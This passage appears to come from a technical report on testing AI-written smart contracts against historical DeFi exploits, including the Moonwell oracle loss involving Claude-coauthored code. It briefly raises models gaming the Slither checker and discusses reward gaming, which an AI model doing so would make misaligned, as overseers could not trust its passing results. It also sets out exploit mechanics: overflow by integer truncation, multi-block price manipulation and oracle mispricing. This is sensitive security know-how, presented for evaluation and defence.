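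Other researchers select attacks by the size of the loss. *SoK* narrowed 337 attacks to 50, partly by giving priority to those with the largest losses. But the amount stolen is a poor guide to the mistake. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tried several measures of an exploit's complexity and found no meaningful correlation with the money it yielded, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. The median theft in CyberChainBench was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, because a single theft of $513 million makes up almost half of the total. A test that weighted attacks by loss would mostly measure how a model did on a few contracts.

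### Causes and chains

Huang and colleagues gave each of the 541 cases one root cause:

| Root cause | Share | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | 32% | The contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is incorrect |
| Price manipulation | 23% | The contract relies on a price that an attacker can distort |
| Access control | 18% | Strangers can use a privileged function, or the contract has a deliberate backdoor |
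| Input validation | 17% | The contract does not check values that the caller supplies |
| Reentrancy | 9% | Another contract can call back before the records are up to date |

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and people then reviewed every case and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the cause or function named. The boundaries between categories are still unclear. SafeMoon's `burn` function and APEMAGA's `family` function both let anyone destroy tokens in somebody else's account, but Huang and colleagues label the SafeMoon flaw as input validation, while Bobadilla and colleagues classify the guard for APEMAGA as access control. Comparisons of a model's results by type of flaw should therefore use one set of labels throughout.

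Reentrancy attacks are the most useful cases for detecting when a model games Slither, but only about 49 of the 541 cases involve reentrancy. If the 94 patchable cases have the same mix, about eight of them do. The deliberate backdoors are of little use for this purpose, because a model asked to write an honest contract is unlikely to include one.

Models may also make different mistakes from the programmers who wrote the attacked contracts. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) reports many long-known flaws in contracts written by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now old models. Human developers often fix such flaws before deployment, so a test of first drafts that averaged over past attacks would give these flaws too little weight.

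BNB Smart Chain accounts for 48% of the CyberChainBench cases, Ethereum for 41%, Arbitrum for 4% and Base for 3%. Five other chains share the rest. All nine can run the same compiled Solidity, so a study restricted to Ethereum has a simpler set-up but excludes more than half of the available attacks.

*TxBench* (2026) combines 308 incidents from the security company BlockSec with 932 from a registry that extends DeFiHackLabs. Seven chains had more than ten incidents each, and no other chain had more than four. Attacks on those seven account for 75.4% of the losses that DeFiLlama, a data site, records for decentralised finance. The remaining quarter of losses happened on chains that the two databases barely cover. This omission does not weaken a test of Solidity code where those chains do not run Solidity.

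### Attacks that take more than one transaction

Nearly all the cases in CyberChainBench are attacks completed in one transaction. Huang and colleagues explain that DeFiHackLabs reproduces each incident in a single test call, which leaves out cases such as manipulated votes, delayed price updates and attacks that must wait for a time lock to expire. Foundry can move a fork's clock and block number forward during a test, so volunteers could reproduce such attacks, but few have.

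*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) examined 298 attacks involving 402 transactions and found that 71.2% of the exploits ran within a single transaction.

The omission matters because a common defence against single-transaction attacks can fail against slower ones. If a model rewrites the EGD reward function to use the average price over the last ten blocks, the replayed theft fails, because it moves the price and restores it within one transaction, which leaves the average unchanged. But a thief with enough money of their own could hold the price at one cent, down from $1, for five blocks. The average would then be about 50 cents, and a user owed $100 would receive 198 EGD instead of 100. Holding the price down is expensive and risky, since other traders can buy the cheap tokens in the meantime. Whether the attack pays depends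 on the size of the pool and the rewards, and replaying the original theft can't determine that.

### Stolen keys and flaws that nobody exploited

Many large thefts do not involve a mistake in the contract. SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that relied on stolen private keys or social engineering, in which a thief tricks a person into giving access. To find these cases, Xiao and colleagues had three language models judge each exploit script using web searches, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

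SlowMist, a security company, keeps a broader list of 1,946 incidents, including a theft from Seedify, a platform for launching new projects. Attackers obtained a developer's private key, changed the settings of an audited bridge contract, and created tokens for themselves. A replay of this attack would succeed against any AI-written version of the bridge that gave the developer the same powers. It would be a reasonable test of whether the design gives one key too much power, though it would do little to show whether the code meets its specification.

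Leaving out failures outside the blockchain is sensible for a test of Solidity, but it limits how much a good result can show about a project's safety. Gattermayer and colleagues included them among their 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, and perfect contract code would not have prevented the two largest losses.

The collections also miss flaws that no attacker has exploited. A contract may have a serious flaw but hold too little money to be worth attacking, or an auditor may find the flaw first. Wu and colleagues warn that public incidents may lean towards common, well-understood types of attack. To compensate, they added findings from Code4rena audits to their study of price attacks, but they acknowledge that new kinds of service may still be underrepresented.

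### Old overflows under a new compiler

The two largest thefts in InvariantEval, from BeautyChain and SmartMesh in April 2018, account for about $1.04 billion of the $1.07 billion lost in its 28 attacks. Both exploited overflows, which Solidity has checked for by default since version 0.8. Code that a model writes for a current compiler will therefore usually withstand both attacks, even if the model took no precautions. Teaching material has the same problem. XREX, a cryptocurrency company, publishes a training set of 47 types of flaw that compiles with version 0.8.18, except for cases such as overflow and underflow, which need an older compiler to reproduce.

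Counting these two as successes would make a model look safer than the test has shown. Researchers could compile the generated code with the 2018 compiler, but then they would be testing for a precaution that programmers rarely need now. It would be more useful to test for the arithmetic mistakes that version 0.8 still allows. A programmer can switch off the checks by putting code in an `unchecked` block, usually to save gas. Converting a number to a smaller type also discards the digits that do not fit, without any error. Here is a version of the BeautyChain calculation with such a conversion:

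```solidity
uint128 amount = uint128(cnt * _value);   // constructed
require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
```

The recorded attack reverts at the multiplication, so this contract would pass a test suite that contained only that attack. With two receivers and a value of 2¹²⁷, though, the product is 2¹²⁸. That fits in a `uint256` but is one more than the largest `uint128`, so the conversion turns it into 0. The balance check then passes, and if the rest of the function is unchanged, each receiver gets 2¹²⁷ units while nothing is deducted from the sender.

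Version 0.8 of the compiler does not prevent rounding errors either, so the pricing flaw that Verite found in the SUT token would be as exploitable under it as under an older version.

### What a clean pass is worth

Suppose that a model's code withstands every attack in a withheld test. If its true failure rate is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

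p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. It gives these bounds:

| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 (reentrancy, if the 94 have the usual mix) | 31% |
| 28 (InvariantEval) | 10% |
| 94 (CyberChainBench patch set) | 3% |
| 325 (estimate without the proxy rule) | 0.9% |

If a model's failure rate were at the 3% upper bound, about 30 of every 1,000 functions it wrote would be exploitable, assuming they were like those in the test. Leaving the two overflow attacks out of InvariantEval raises its bound from 10% to 11%.

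The cases are not fully independent either. The tokens grok and HoppyFrog both lost money through a `swapForEth` function, and both guards limit how many tokens it may sell at once. A model that handles one correctly will probably handle the other. If every case in InvariantEval had a near duplicate like this, the 28 cases would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the bound would be 19%.

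These bounds apply only to code and attacks like the ones in the sample. Every case comes from a contract that a human programmer got wrong, so the model's failure rate on ordinary requests could well be lower. The rate could be much higher on attacks that take several transactions or on flaws in a new kind of service, and adding more single-transaction thefts to the sample would not show this.

### The Moonwell loss

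Tests based on past attacks would probably have missed the failure at Moonwell in February 2026. Moonwell runs a lending service where people deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens. If the value of someone's collateral falls too low, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. The contracts get their prices from an oracle.

One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which represents ether that its owner has staked through the exchange Coinbase. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and ether was worth a little under $2,000. The price calculation should have been

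1.12 ether per cbETH × about $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new oracle used only the first number. It skipped the multiplication and reported 1.12 as a price in dollars.

The mistake took effect on 15 February, when Moonwell carried out a proposal to change how its markets received price data. Automated liquidators reacted within the same block and seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, but at the reported price those tokens covered only about $1,200 of debt. The borrowers lost their collateral, and most of what they owed stayed unpaid. Other users borrowed cbETH against tiny deposits and kept it. The bad debt came to $1.78 million, including $1.03 million in cbETH, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account on a site that reports on crypto losses.

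Moonwell's risk manager cut the cbETH borrowing limit after four minutes. The liquidations continued because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that 181 users were affected.

#### Claude's part in the mistake

The commit that introduced the error lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) records the case as harm from faulty code that an AI system helped to write. It is less clear whether Claude made the mistake or failed to notice it. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as better handling of signed numbers, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that the reported price is above zero. The missing multiplication is not on that list, but Rekt still blames the AI for the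 error.

Many others also missed the misconfiguration. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, commented on the change, human reviewers approved it, and 99.1% of the votes favoured the proposal. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Pashov, the security auditor who drew public attention to Claude's involvement, later accepted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough.

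No account of the case suggests that Claude left out the multiplication to satisfy a checker, which would be reward gaming, or that training on tool verdicts contributed to the mistake. The test for a positive price could not catch the error, though, because $1.12 is above zero. The mistake fits what Do and colleagues call logic vulnerabilities, in which the code runs as written but the design is wrong. Their examples include unsafe pricing formulas.

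#### Which check would have caught it

The closest past attack was on Moonwell itself. In November 2025, an oracle priced one wrsETH, another token based on staked ether, at about 1.65 million ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes an attacker borrowing large amounts within 30 seconds of the false price.

Suppose researchers had adapted that attack to cbETH and run it against the February change. The attacker would deposit cbETH and try to borrow far more than it was worth. But the new oracle undervalued cbETH, so the contract would lend almost nothing against it. The attack would fail, and the scorer would record the faulty version as safe. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to think of a variant themselves, in which the attacker deposits something else and borrows cbETH.

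A test on a fork could have found the error without any attack. The proposal changed the source of the price data, which should have left the price itself almost unchanged:

```solidity
// constructed
uint256 oldPrice = oracle.getUnderlyingPrice(cbETHMarket);
executeProposal();
uint256 newPrice = oracle.getUnderlyingPrice(cbETHMarket);
assertApproxEqRel(newPrice, oldPrice, 0.05e18);   // within 5%
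```

With an old price of about $2,200 and a new one of $1.12, the assertion fails. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who similarly argued that automated integration tests catch errors like this whether a person or an AI wrote the code. He said Moonwell had tests, but none that checked whether the price was plausible.

A fuzzer that searches for profit would also have had a good chance of catching the error if Moonwell had run it on a fork after the change. It would only have needed to deposit a few dollars' worth of another token, borrow cbETH and sell it. Like a replayed attack, the fuzzer and the price test both depend on the state of the real chain, but neither requires someone to have already exploited the error. The price test does need a reference price, however. If Moonwell were listing a token for the first time, it would have no old oracle price, and the developers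 would have to take one from an exchange.
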